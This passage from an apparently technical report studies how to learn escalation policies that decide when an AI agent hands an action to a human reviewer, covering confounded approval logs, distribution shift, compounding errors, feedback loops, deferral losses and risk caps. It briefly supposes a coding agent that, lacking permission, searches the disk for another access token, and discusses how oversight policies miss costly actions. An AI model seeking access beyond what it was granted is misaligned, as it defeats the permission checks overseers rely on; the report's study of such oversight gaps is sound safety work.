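1 + (w − 1)/Λ and 1 + Λ × (w − 1).

The method searches this range for the weights that give the proposed policy its worst score. It then adjusts the policy, and the rule for handing cases to people, to get the best score under those weights, and repeats. In Gao and Yin's small example, the correct Λ is 4, and treating everyone scores −1.0 in the worst case. The human's score of −1.2 is lower, and therefore better, so the method leaves the decision to the human.

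CARED first estimates a range for the average outcome of each action. If the two ranges don't overlap, one action is clearly better. CARED also considers how well the expert's choices turned out, whereas a simple rule would defer to the expert whenever the ranges overlap. The penalty for an action is the most by which the other action could outperform it. In the cautious version, the penalty for deferring is the lowest estimate for the action the expert rejected, minus the outcome the expert got.

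For example, suppose higher scores are better, action A's average score is between 4 and 8, and action B's is between 5 and 7. The cost of choosing A is 7 − 4 = 3, and the cost of choosing B is 8 − 5 = 3. If the expert chose A and scored 7, deferring has the lowest cost, 5 − 7 = −2. If the expert chose A and scored 1, deferring has the highest cost, 5 − 1 = 4. Over many cases, CARED learns to defer in situations where the expert tends to do well.

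Both papers tested their methods on similar artificial data with a true Λ of about 12. ConfHAI did better than the human when the assumed Λ was near the true value. In Ghoummaid and Shalit's version, CARED did better than the human at every value they tried, while ConfHAI often did worse when Λ was wrong. They suggest this is partly because CARED also models outcomes, while ConfHAI relies on reweighting alone.

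Ghoummaid and Shalit also used data from a trial of intensive child care for premature babies, with simulated outcomes and one feature hidden. They built an artificial expert who always chose correctly when the mother had worked during pregnancy, as the mother had in 59% of cases. CARED did best when it deferred about 60% of cases, which suggests it had learned where the expert was reliable.

Gao and Yin tested ConfHAI on credit applications and stroke patients, again with simulated human decisions. They also tested it on sentences that five real annotators had labelled, but they simulated the outcomes and created the confounding by removing selected cases. ConfHAI and a version that chooses among individual reviewers gave the best results over a wide range of assumed values of Λ. None of these experiments involves harms as rare as those in the running example.

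Choosing Λ is the main difficulty, because no one can tell from the log how much information is missing from it. In the delete-command example, the odds of approval in the log are about 94 to 1. For a live database, the real odds are 1 to 19, so Λ would have to be about 1,800. Both papers' tests on artificial data used values only up to about 55. At that value, each approved command could represent at most 1.6 commands, so the 5 recorded harms could represent about 8, and the highest possible risk would be 0.08%. A policy with a 0.1% threshold would still act on every command. The estimate crosses that threshold only when Λ is above about 94. When reviewers are very good at spotting danger, Λ therefore has to be very large, and a builder who picks a moderate value may think the policy is cautious when it is not.

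Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest adjusting Λ until the policy defers as many cases as the organisation can handle. This is practical, but the level of caution then depends on staffing rather than on how much the log leaves out.

CARED's theoretical guarantee also does not cover the cases where a rare, costly harm occurs. Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that the best choice under their costs is at least as good as the expert's in any case where the estimated ranges contain the outcomes that the actions would produce. But the ranges describe averages. If acting carries a 0.3% to 2.3% risk of a $10,000 loss, its average cost is between $30 and $230, a range that does not include the loss itself.

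Both methods require overlap, so neither can help with cases that people always treated alike. They also assume that the people who receive deferred cases will decide as the people in the log did. A developer at the keyboard may know that a database is only a test copy, but a reviewer on another team who receives the same command through a queue may not, and deferring to that reviewer would not supply the missing information.

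## What changes once the learned policy is in use?

Once a policy is running, the reviewers can differ from those in the log. The cases also change, partly because of the policy itself. A policy that did well on held-out cases from the old log can start missing costly cases even if no one alters it.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Some shifts introduce new kinds of cases. Suppose a company trains its policy on commands that edit code, then connects the coding agent to its payment system. The log contains no refunds, so the model scores a $50,000 refund by its resemblance to other commands. The refund may resemble a routine call to an outside service.

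The base rate can also change while costly and ordinary cases each look the same as before. Suppose thieves obtain a batch of card numbers, and fraud rises from 0.1% to 0.5% of purchases. This makes the odds of fraud about five times as high for every purchase, so one that the model scores at 0.05% has a true risk of about 0.25%. The policy lets it through, even though that risk is well above the 0.1% threshold. The builder can correct the scores by adding a constant to the log-odds, but only after noticing the change. A team with 1,000 cases a week expects one costly case at a base rate of 0.1% and two at 0.2%. Even at the lower rate, about a quarter of weeks have two or more, so a doubling could take a couple of months to detect.

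The third kind of shift changes the link between signals and harm. Suppose deleting a database with "test" in its name was always harmless, until one team started keeping live customer records in such a database. The commands look the same and the base rate barely moves, but the risk of these commands has risen sharply. Adjusting every score by the same constant can't correct this, because the scores are wrong for one kind of command and still right for the others. The builder needs new outcome data for that kind of command.

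### When a newer model proposes the actions

Replacing the agent also changes the cases, even if the users and their tasks stay the same, because each case in an agent's log is a situation plus the action the agent proposed.

Suppose an older model stopped whenever it lacked permission, while its successor searches the disk for another access token. Users of the older model never had to judge such a search, so a policy trained on their choices may treat it like any other file search. The newer model may also work for longer without getting stuck, and so reach situations that the older one never did. The log therefore goes out of date faster when agents improve, and a company that changes models every few months may always be training its policy on the choices people made about the previous model.

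Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured a gap of this sort between a weaker and a stronger coding model in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They converted the models' runs into points in a numerical space and found that the two sets of points moved further apart as the runs went on.

### Why errors compound

Each of an agent's actions affects the situation it faces next, so one mistake can lead to others. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that if a policy learned by imitation makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations an expert gets into, its expected number of mistakes over a task of T steps can be as high as T²ε. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the expected number of mistakes.

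The reasoning is short. The policy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake at any given step. A mistake can lead to a situation that the expert never got into, where the log is no guide, so in the worst case every later step is wrong too. Adding up the possible starting points gives

expected mistakes ≈ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2.

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, this is about 5 mistakes. If each step were a separate case, the expected number would be 0.1.

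The argument applies to escalation when one approval affects what comes next. If a coding agent misreads an instruction and the policy lets it continue, the repository may soon be in a state that no user in the log would have allowed, and the policy has to judge the next command without a similar example. Card purchases, hotline calls and arriving patients are mostly independent. Missing one fraud doesn't make the next purchase harder to judge, so errors add up without compounding.

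An escalation can also stop errors from compounding, because a person can then put the run back on track. If someone did this every 10 steps in the example above, the expected number of mistakes would fall from about 5 to 0.55. A missed escalation early in a run therefore does more harm than the formula for single cases implies.

Later theory is more favorable to imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the number of example runs needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. This result assumes that one model is trained for all steps with the usual logarithmic loss, that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and that the model can represent the expert's behavior. Reviewers at a permission prompt fit the last two assumptions poorly, because they are inconsistent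 and sometimes know things the log leaves out. Foster and colleagues prove that with inconsistent experts, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three cases. If the model can represent the expert exactly, more data is enough. If it can't, but the expert sometimes reaches every situation the model will meet, the builder can correct for the shift with a simulator and the existing log. If the expert never reaches some of those situations, only asking the expert further questions will help. Careful users who stop an agent at the first sign of trouble produce a log of this last kind. A log from careless users may cover more of what the policy needs, provided they react sensibly once something has gone wrong.

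*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task for robots with continuous movements. That result does not carry over to escalation policies, because the choice between acting and escalating is discrete.

### How DAgger changes the training data

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The builder first trains a policy on the expert's runs. The policy then runs, and its mistakes lead it into situations the expert would have avoided. The expert labels each of those situations with the right action, and the builder adds them to the data, retrains on all of it and repeats.

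The extra cost compared with the expert then grows as u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T when the damage is permanent, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain imitation. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for cases like a deleted production database, which escalation policies are meant to catch.

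DAgger does not solve the problem that costly cases are rare either. It collects the situations the policy encounters, so if only one case in a thousand is costly, most of the expert's new labels will be for harmless ones.

Recent work has adapted the method to language-model agents. Lauffer and colleagues let a weaker model start a coding task and had a stronger one take over at a random turn. In one run, the weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, which the stronger one then found and fixed. Training on the stronger model's part of such runs increased the number of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, by 13–14% over plain imitation. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, had a weaker and a stronger model alternate turn by turn and collected the stronger model's answer at every turn. The two small models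 they trained this way solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the same benchmark, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative method.

These results suggest that compounding errors are a real problem in agent runs. They are little help in deciding when to escalate, because the takeovers happened at random.

### Retraining on the policy's own decisions

When cases are independent, errors don't compound within a task, but the policy can still affect later cases by changing the log used for its next training. People judged every case before launch, but afterwards they see only the cases that the policy escalates.

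Suppose 20 of the 100 costly cases in the running example are leaked access tokens, and people escalated 3 of them. The policy learns to act on all leaks. Another 100,000 cases bring 20 more leaks, and the new log records "act" for each one. If the builder combines the logs, the share of leaks labeled "escalate" falls from 15% to 7.5%, and after five such rounds it is 2.5%. If the builder discards the original log as out of date, the share is zero.

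The usual accuracy check also becomes easier to pass. If the policy escalates 10,000 of 100,000 cases and its own decisions fill in the other 90,000 labels, an exact copy of the policy will agree with at least 90% of the log, whatever people decided on the escalated cases. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied a related process, in which each new round of training data mixed human labels with labels from the previous model. It found that retraining made image classifiers more accurate but also more biased.

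Similar loops occur in other fields. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes software that sends police to the neighborhoods where it predicts crime. The police discover incidents only where they go, and those incidents become the data for the next prediction. In lending, a model's later training data may contain only the loans it approved (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2026). *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a minimal example in which every model in a range accepts the same single kind of applicant. These applicants all have the same outcome, so none of the models' data show what the rejected applicants would have done.

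The loop is weaker for harms that people notice, such as a deleted branch, because the builder can add those cases to the log as misses.

Users can also drop out of the logged data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a speech-recognition example in which later training data come only from native speakers, so the model may become even more skewed towards them. Similarly, a developer tired of needless escalations may switch the policy off, and the builder then loses the cases that would have shown where it was too cautious.

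The policy may also improve some labels. If 80 of the 10,000 cases it escalates are costly, then 0.8% of the cases reviewers see are costly instead of 0.1%, and research on rare targets suggests that reviewers would miss a smaller share of them. This helps only with the cases that reach reviewers. Sending them a random sample of the rest would break the feedback loop between the policy's choices and its training labels.

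### Copying habits instead of recognizing danger

A model can also predict human choices from clues that have nothing to do with danger. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking from the light. It does well on recorded drives but badly on the road, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake.

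They also report an experiment by other researchers with two policies in a realistic driving game. Only one policy's input included where the car had recently been.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information drove worse, even though it predicted the human driver's actions better. In the most common version of this failure, the policy copies the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

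An escalation log can contain the same problem. Suppose people take over an agent 10 times in 10,000 steps and keep control for 10 steps each time. A model that repeats the previous step's choice is wrong only at the start and end of each takeover, so it matches the log 99.8% of the time and predicts 90 of the 100 steps under human control. In use, it starts by acting, repeats that choice, and never escalates. Keeping only the first step of each takeover removes this clue. Other clues can be harder to spot, such as an incident number that staff create only after deciding to escalate, or a reviewer's name that appears only on escalated cases.

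Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. The model in de Haan and colleagues' experiments had all the relevant inputs, so plain imitation would have found the right rule with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. They attribute the failure to ordinary distribution shift, made worse because the model's own actions affect its later inputs. To fix it, de Haan and colleagues test which inputs matter by running candidate policies or asking the expert a few well-chosen questions, while Spencer and colleagues reweight the existing data with a simulator. Spencer and colleagues seem right about the experiments, but a real log is finite and often incomplete. On either account, a test on held-out cases from the same log will not reveal the problem.

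### What happened on the hardest drives

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study mainly by researchers at the self-driving company Waymo, tested whether imitation fails most where the stakes are highest. The researchers cut more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving into 10-second scenarios, and a separate model ranked the scenarios by how likely a collision or near miss was.

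The study compared plain imitation with a version trained in a simulator, where the policy's own actions affect what happens next. A third method, also trained in the simulator, combined imitation with a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. The study counted any collision or departure from the road as a failure.

| Method | Training scenarios | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered relative to the human driver |
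|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | All | 9.74% | 4.35% | 99.0% |
| Imitation in a simulator | All | 7.28% | 2.48% | 99.6% |
| Imitation plus penalty | All | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95.3% |
| Plain imitation | Hardest 10% | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation in a simulator | Hardest 10% | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Imitation plus penalty | Hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

Any driver would probably do worse on the hardest scenarios, so the first row alone is weak evidence, and comparing the methods is more informative. Practising in the simulator removed some of the failures on the hardest 1%, and the method with the penalty removed many more. Yet imitation in a simulator had the lowest failure rate overall. When trained on all scenarios, it failed about twice as often on the hardest drives as the method with the penalty, but a builder who looked only at the average would have chosen it.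 The penalty also made the car more hesitant, as the last column shows.

The other road users in these tests replayed their recorded movements and could not react, which caused some collisions that a real driver might have avoided. The results are also four years old, and researchers have since applied the same combination of imitation and explicit rewards to robots that learn while a person supervises them. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) uses human corrections as hints about what to try, because the corrections are often poor. With this method, a two-armed robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, whereas it never completed the task with a more direct mixture of imitation and rewards.

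### People take over late, and often because progress has stalled

Supervised robots also provide evidence about when people step in. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the path.

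Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, with a computer program as the expert and the same amount of expert data in each condition. Their measure of failed runs rose from 2.14 with short delays to 4.33 with average ones and 6.69 with long ones. In a simpler driving simulator, human supervisors delayed without being prompted. Some reacted too slowly, and others saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow as a policy improves and people come to trust it, which would make the later logs of a good policy worse than the early ones.

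In an escalation log, a late takeover produces wrong labels. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction at step 1 and the user stops it at step 10, after it has deleted the first of several branches. The log then labels nine steps "act" even though the run was already going wrong. Relabelling all nine as "escalate" would be too crude, since some of them were harmless.

Zhu and colleagues address this by asking supervisors afterwards how late their corrections came, on a four-point scale, and using the answers to learn which earlier actions were probably to blame. On a simulated highway, 34% of runs with this method ended in a crash or similar failure, compared with 85% when the policy only imitated the corrections. With rougher estimates of the delay, the figure was 58%. A coding tool could ask a similar question after a user cancels a task, although users may not bother to answer.

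Teegavarapu and colleagues studied what prompts people to take over. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a reference model to estimate how close the robot was to success at each moment. They compared the explanation that people react to a poor action with the explanation that people react when the robot has made too little progress over the last several steps.

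| Prediction rule | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress is too low | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Lack of progress was the better predictor of intervention on cases not used to fit the rule, though more than four in five of its alarms were false. According to the study, participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. If they had been instructed to do so, that would partly explain why lack of progress predicted their interventions.

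This is a bad sign for policies meant to catch costly cases. An agent about to delete a production database may be making rapid progress, so a model that has learned to recognize stalled work would let it continue. The corrections were also unreliable, since 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before.

Earlier takeovers would produce better labels. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a method that shows supervisors where the robot is heading so that they can take over sooner. When a supervisor steps in, the method also applies the correction to the next few predicted situations, assuming the same response would still be right there. It needed fewer human demonstrations than earlier methods in driving and robot-arm simulators. Looking too few steps ahead leaves out dangerous situations, while looking too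 many ahead applies the correction where it no longer fits. A permission prompt could similarly show which files a command would delete, but predicting the effects of an arbitrary script is much harder than predicting a car's path over the next few seconds.

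## What does a decision-theoretic policy do differently?

Imitation learning trains one model to output a choice. A decision-theoretic policy instead applies the cost rule to a model's risk estimate, which keeps that estimate separate from the organisation's stated costs.

The separation helps when costs change. Suppose a new law raises the fines for lost data, so that a miss in the running example costs $100,000 instead of $10,000. The builder lowers the threshold from 0.1% to 0.01% and leaves the model alone. A policy that imitates people would not change until the staff had become more careful and had logged enough new choices to retrain it.

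Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, argued for training on the data as they stand and applying the costs afterwards. The most common method was to resample the training data, and Elkan also proved the correct way to do that. To make a model's default 50% cutoff behave like a threshold t, the builder multiplies the number of harmless cases by t/(1 − t). In the running example, that keeps 100 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Under the new law, it would keep 10, and the builder would have to train a new model on the smaller dataset.

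The general threshold uses the costs of all four results:

threshold = (false alarm − correct action) / [(false alarm − correct action) + (miss − caught harm)].

With the example's figures this is (10 − 0) / [(10 − 0) + (10,000 − 10)], or 0.1%.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) also describes a fallback for models that rank cases well but give poor probabilities. The builder tries many cutoffs on cases held out of training and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. If the costs change, the builder repeats the search but keeps the same model. The held-out data needs to include enough costly cases to tell one cutoff from another.

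### When the reviewer can be wrong

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the rule for a small language model that can hand a task to a stronger one. The stronger model takes the place of the human reviewer. Call the small model's chance of success b and the stronger model's chance q, with r and H as before. At the last step:

- Acting costs (1 − b) × H on average.
- Escalating costs r + (1 − q) × H.
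- Escalating is therefore cheaper when b < q − r/H.

Suppose a review costs $10, an error costs $10,000, and the reviewer is right with probability q = 0.95. An escalation then costs $510 on average, because the review costs $10 and one in twenty escalations ends in a $10,000 error. The small model should therefore escalate when its chance of success is below 0.949. With a perfect reviewer, an escalation would cost $10 and the threshold would be 0.999.

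Shaikh's rule gives a much higher threshold than the earlier formula for reviewers who miss some harms, r/(s × H), because Shaikh's reviewer redoes the whole task and can fail where the small model would have succeeded. Under the earlier formula, a reviewer who stops 95% of harms raises the threshold only from 0.1% to 0.105%, while Shaikh's rule raises it to 5.1%. Someone who only approves or blocks a command can overlook a harm, but will rarely turn a safe command into a harmful one.

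One formula covers both situations. If the reviewer stops a share s of the harms and causes harm in a share e of the cases that would have been safe, escalating is worthwhile when

p > (r/H + e) / (s + e).

| Reviewer | Escalate when the risk is above |
|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.1% |
| Misses 5% of harms, never causes one | 0.105% |
| Misses 5% of harms, causes harm in 0.1% of safe cases | 0.21% |
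| Misses 5% of harms, causes harm in 5% of safe cases | 5.1% |

Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling a safe case doubles the threshold, so the two error rates are worth measuring separately. In Shaikh's test on 257 short programming tasks, the small model solved 62.3% and the stronger one 80.9%. But the stronger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed and, judging by its total, failed 6 of the 160 that the small one solved. With the example's costs, using a single q of 0.809 gives a threshold of 19% risk of failure, while using both rates gives about 6.5%, if they hold at every level of risk.

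### Deciding while the work is under way

An agent can decide whether to escalate before the last step. In the sequential version, the policy starts with the small model's usual success rate and updates this estimate after every step. Suppose the rate is 60%, which is odds of 3 to 2. If the latest signal is twice as common in runs that fail as in runs that succeed, the odds halve to 3 to 4 and the estimate drops to 43%. One signal is how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The policy learns how much each signal should change the estimate from past runs with known results.

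A simple rule compares escalating now with finishing alone, using the threshold q − r/H plus the cost of the remaining steps divided by H. This rule ignores the value of waiting, since the next few steps may show, at almost no cost, whether escalation is needed. The optimal policy is computed backward from the last step. At each earlier step, it compares the cost of escalating now with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost from there on. Shaikh proves that, under a simplified model of the signals, this gives one threshold per step, and the threshold may rise or fall during the run.

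In a simulation with 40 steps, the small model succeeded 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%.

| Policy | Correct answers | Tasks escalated | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0% | 0.080 |
| Stronger model only | 90.1% | 100% | 0.150 |
| Simple rule | 93.4% | 68% | 0.129 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 40% | 0.111 |

The simple rule escalated 62% of the tasks at the first step. The optimal policy mostly waited, and its threshold stayed at 8% or less until the last step, when it rose to 75%. A single fixed threshold, tuned to the simulation, reached 95.8% at the same cost, so the backward calculation added very little. The mixed policies' advantage over the stronger model may not hold outside the simulation, which assumes that the stronger model is equally reliable on easy and hard tasks. The programming test contradicts that assumption.

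Shaikh tried only a fixed threshold on the programming tasks. Escalating partway through an answer gave about 75% accuracy and generated 30% less text than finishing every answer before deciding whether to escalate. The test used one pair of models and one set of tasks, and failures were common, so it is weak evidence about rare harms.

Waiting does little harm in this model because the only large loss comes from a wrong final answer. But a coding agent can destroy a database at step 12 of 40, so it has to apply the last-step rule before every irreversible action.

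### Learning to defer

Shaikh's rule treats the reviewer's reliability as fixed, whereas learning to defer estimates it for each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that if all errors are equally bad, the best policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

As in imitation learning, training minimises a surrogate loss, which is a smooth substitute for the count of errors. A surrogate is consistent if, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the real loss.

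Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. If the model puts probability P_true on the correct answer and P_defer on deferring, the loss on that case is

−ln(P_true) − k × ln(P_defer),

where k is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Suppose there are two possible answers with a 70% and a 30% chance of being correct, and the expert is right 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model divides its probability in the proportions 70 : 30 : 90. "Defer" gets the largest share, 47%, so the model defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the first answer would get the largest share and the model would decide for itself.

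An inconsistent surrogate loss can fail badly. In one image-recognition test, a model trained with an earlier loss learned never to defer. The model's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so deferring never looked worthwhile. More data may not fix this, because the wrong policy gives a lower loss.

Consistency guarantees less when the model is simple. Mozannar and colleagues built an artificial problem that two linear rules, one for answering and one for deferring, could solve without error. Every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can always find one. They proposed a surrogate loss suited to such problems but could not determine whether it was consistent in the usual sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning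 to Defer* (2024) searches for losses with both properties.

The larger obstacle for an escalation policy is the data, because each training case needs both the expert's decision and the true label. Mozannar and Sontag reduce the number of expert decisions needed by training a model on some cases to predict the expert's errors and using it to fill in the rest. This doesn't solve the problem for a log of approvals, which has enough human decisions but too few outcomes.

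### When there are more cases than reviewers

The cost rule escalates every case above the threshold, however many there are. If reviewers can't keep up, the policy should send them the cases with the largest expected loss. A case with a 0.2% chance of losing $100,000 has an expected loss of $200, so it goes ahead of a case with a 5% chance of losing $1,000, which has an expected loss of $50. If the last case that fits into the day's queue has an expected loss of $40, the effective cost of a review that day is $40, because any new case would have to displace that one.

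Mozannar and colleagues train the policy with a limit on the share of cases it can defer. Alves and colleagues object that staffing changes from day to day, so the policy should take the current limits as an input when it runs. They also advise against training the model to specialise in the cases it will keep, because it would then be worst at the cases it normally defers, which it also has to handle when the experts are away.

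DeCCaF uses one model to estimate whether an alert is real fraud and another to estimate whether a particular analyst would judge it correctly. A solver then assigns the alerts in each batch without exceeding anyone's capacity. Training needs only one analyst's decision per case, as in a working log, but it also needs the true label.

DeCCaF was tested on a million artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A screening model raised alerts, and nine simulated analysts and an automatic classifier shared them about equally. DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The table, calculated from the reported costs, compares DeCCaF with random assignment.

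| Cost of a missed fraud | Saving with fewer alerts | Saving with more alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 false alarms | 16% | 19% |
| 17.5 false alarms | 15% | 9% |
| 88 false alarms | 1% | 15% |

The 1% saving is too small to distinguish from chance. In both settings where a missed fraud cost as much as 88 false alarms, the model of the analysts was also worse than guessing at ranking their chances of being right. This is probably because these analysts missed a fraud in only about 0.3% of their decisions, which left roughly nine misses per analyst to learn from.

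*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio et al., 2023) found something similar with 50 simulated analysts and 300 test scenarios. With the full pool of analysts, assigning suspicious cases to people at random gave a total loss of 746–768. Methods that modelled each analyst gave 765–790, and a model working alone gave 918. The researchers suspect that modelling the analysts didn't help because the training data contained too few frauds. It did help when the analysts' behavior was simpler, for example relying on only a few features. A company with few recorded misses should probably start with a good risk estimate and random assignment.

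Another way to save reviewers' time is to ask them about only part of each case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, had a language model assess about 3,400 research papers on ten aspects, then chose which aspects a human should assess as well. With 20–30% of the human input, their method predicted the final review score about as well as it did with full human review. In their linear version, an aspect is worth asking about if it affects the result and the model's assessment leaves a lot of doubt about it. A coding agent could likewise ask only whether a database is live, which is quicker than having someone review the whole command. However, a review score is an everyday outcome rather than a rare, costly one, and the method treats human assessments as correct.

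### When nobody can state the costs

Some organisations can't agree on how bad a miss is. Ling and Sheng mention setting the cost ratio to the number of common cases per rare one as a stopgap. That gives 999 in the running example, which happens to be about right. But if harms became half as common, the stopgap would double the assumed cost of each one, even though each harm would be no worse than before.

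**Capping the miss rate.** The Neyman–Pearson approach sets a maximum miss rate and minimizes false alarms within that limit. If a policy is tuned only until its observed miss rate meets the cap, its true miss rate can still exceed it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tuned this way on 1,000 simulated datasets with a 5% cap, and the true rate was above 5% in about half of them. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) similarly criticizes cost-based training for giving no explicit control over the true error rate.

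Tong and colleagues' method holds some costly cases out of training, scores them with the trained model, and sets the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. If the threshold catches all n held-out cases, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds a cap α is at most (1 − α)^n. A 5% cap with 95% confidence therefore needs at least 59 held-out costly cases. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) cites a rare-cancer dataset with only 31 costly cases in total, and offers a version of the method that has no such minimum but relies on a specific statistical model of the data. In the running example, holding out 50 of the 100 costly cases could support a cap no lower than 5.8% at the same confidence.

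The guarantee holds if future costly cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. It doesn't limit false alarms, so one costly command that looks completely routine can push the threshold so low that nearly everything goes to a person.

**Conformal risk control.** Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the average loss instead. The builder takes n calibration cases with known outcomes and picks the least cautious threshold for which

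(total loss on the n cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss on one case and α is now the cap on the average loss. For a cap on the miss rate, the calibration cases are all costly ones, and each miss counts as 1. This takes fewer cases than the Neyman–Pearson method.

| Cap on the miss rate | Fewest costly cases, conformal | Fewest costly cases, Neyman–Pearson at 95% confidence |
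|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

The smaller numbers come with a weaker guarantee, because the conformal cap holds only on average over the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. The policy from one particular set can exceed the cap by a wide margin.

The same method can cap losses in dollars. With 100,000 calibration cases, a largest loss of $10,000 and a cap of $2 per case, the policy may miss at most 19 costly cases. If a single case could cost $901,000, as in the earlier example of unequal losses, no threshold meets the condition and the method escalates everything.

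Conformal risk control also assumes that the next case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning it could equally well have been one of them. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that this assumption may fail in practice. Replacing the agent's underlying model, for example, would break it. The calibration cases must also be independent of the training data, as *ReCIRC* (2026) specifies. Finally, the loss must never rise as the policy becomes more cautious. Losses from misses meet this condition, but total cost does not, because more caution means more reviews. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the true average loss can be almost as high as B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the condition for stable procedures, roughly those whose result barely depends on any one case.

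A cap on the overall miss rate doesn't protect every kind of costly case. If leaked tokens make up 5% of costly cases, a policy can miss all of them and still meet a 5% cap.

**Weighting the worst losses.** Conditional value at risk is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the worst 0.1% of cases in the running example, it is $10,000 if the policy never escalates, $8,601 for a perfect copy of the log, $2,008 for the risk-based policy and $10 if the policy always escalates. A builder who minimised this measure alone would therefore send every case to a person, so it makes sense only alongside a review budget or the ordinary average cost. Minimising it on a log guarantees nothing about future losses without further assumptions. The estimate here rests on 100 cases and omits the largest possible loss if the log doesn't contain it.

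### Objections to expected-cost rules

The most serious practical objection is that probability estimates are least reliable where data are scarcest, which is where an escalation policy most depends on them. Shaikh proves that, at the break-even threshold, the extra cost per case is at most H times the average error in the estimated probability. With a $10,000 loss, an average error of 0.1 percentage points could cost up to $10 per case, as much as reviewing everything. In Shaikh's simulation, giving 30% of the failing runs the signals of successful ones cut accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. The policy also escalated only 37% of tasks instead of 47%, because those failures looked safe. Calibration alone is not a sufficient test either, because a model that assigns a 0.1% risk to every case in the running example is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between cases.

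A builder can respond by escalating kinds of commands for which there is little data. Elkan describes a standard correction for small samples, Laplace smoothing, which estimates the risk as (harms + 1) / (cases + 2). With this correction, the estimated risk of a new kind of command falls below 0.1% only after about 1,000 cases without harm. A builder who wants 95% confidence that the risk is that low needs about 3,000. At $10 a review, that is $10,000 to $30,000 for each kind of command, or the cost of one to three misses. This is reasonable for common commands but too expensive for a long list of unusual ones. Imitation doesn't avoid the problem, because a model of human choices has the same gaps in its data.

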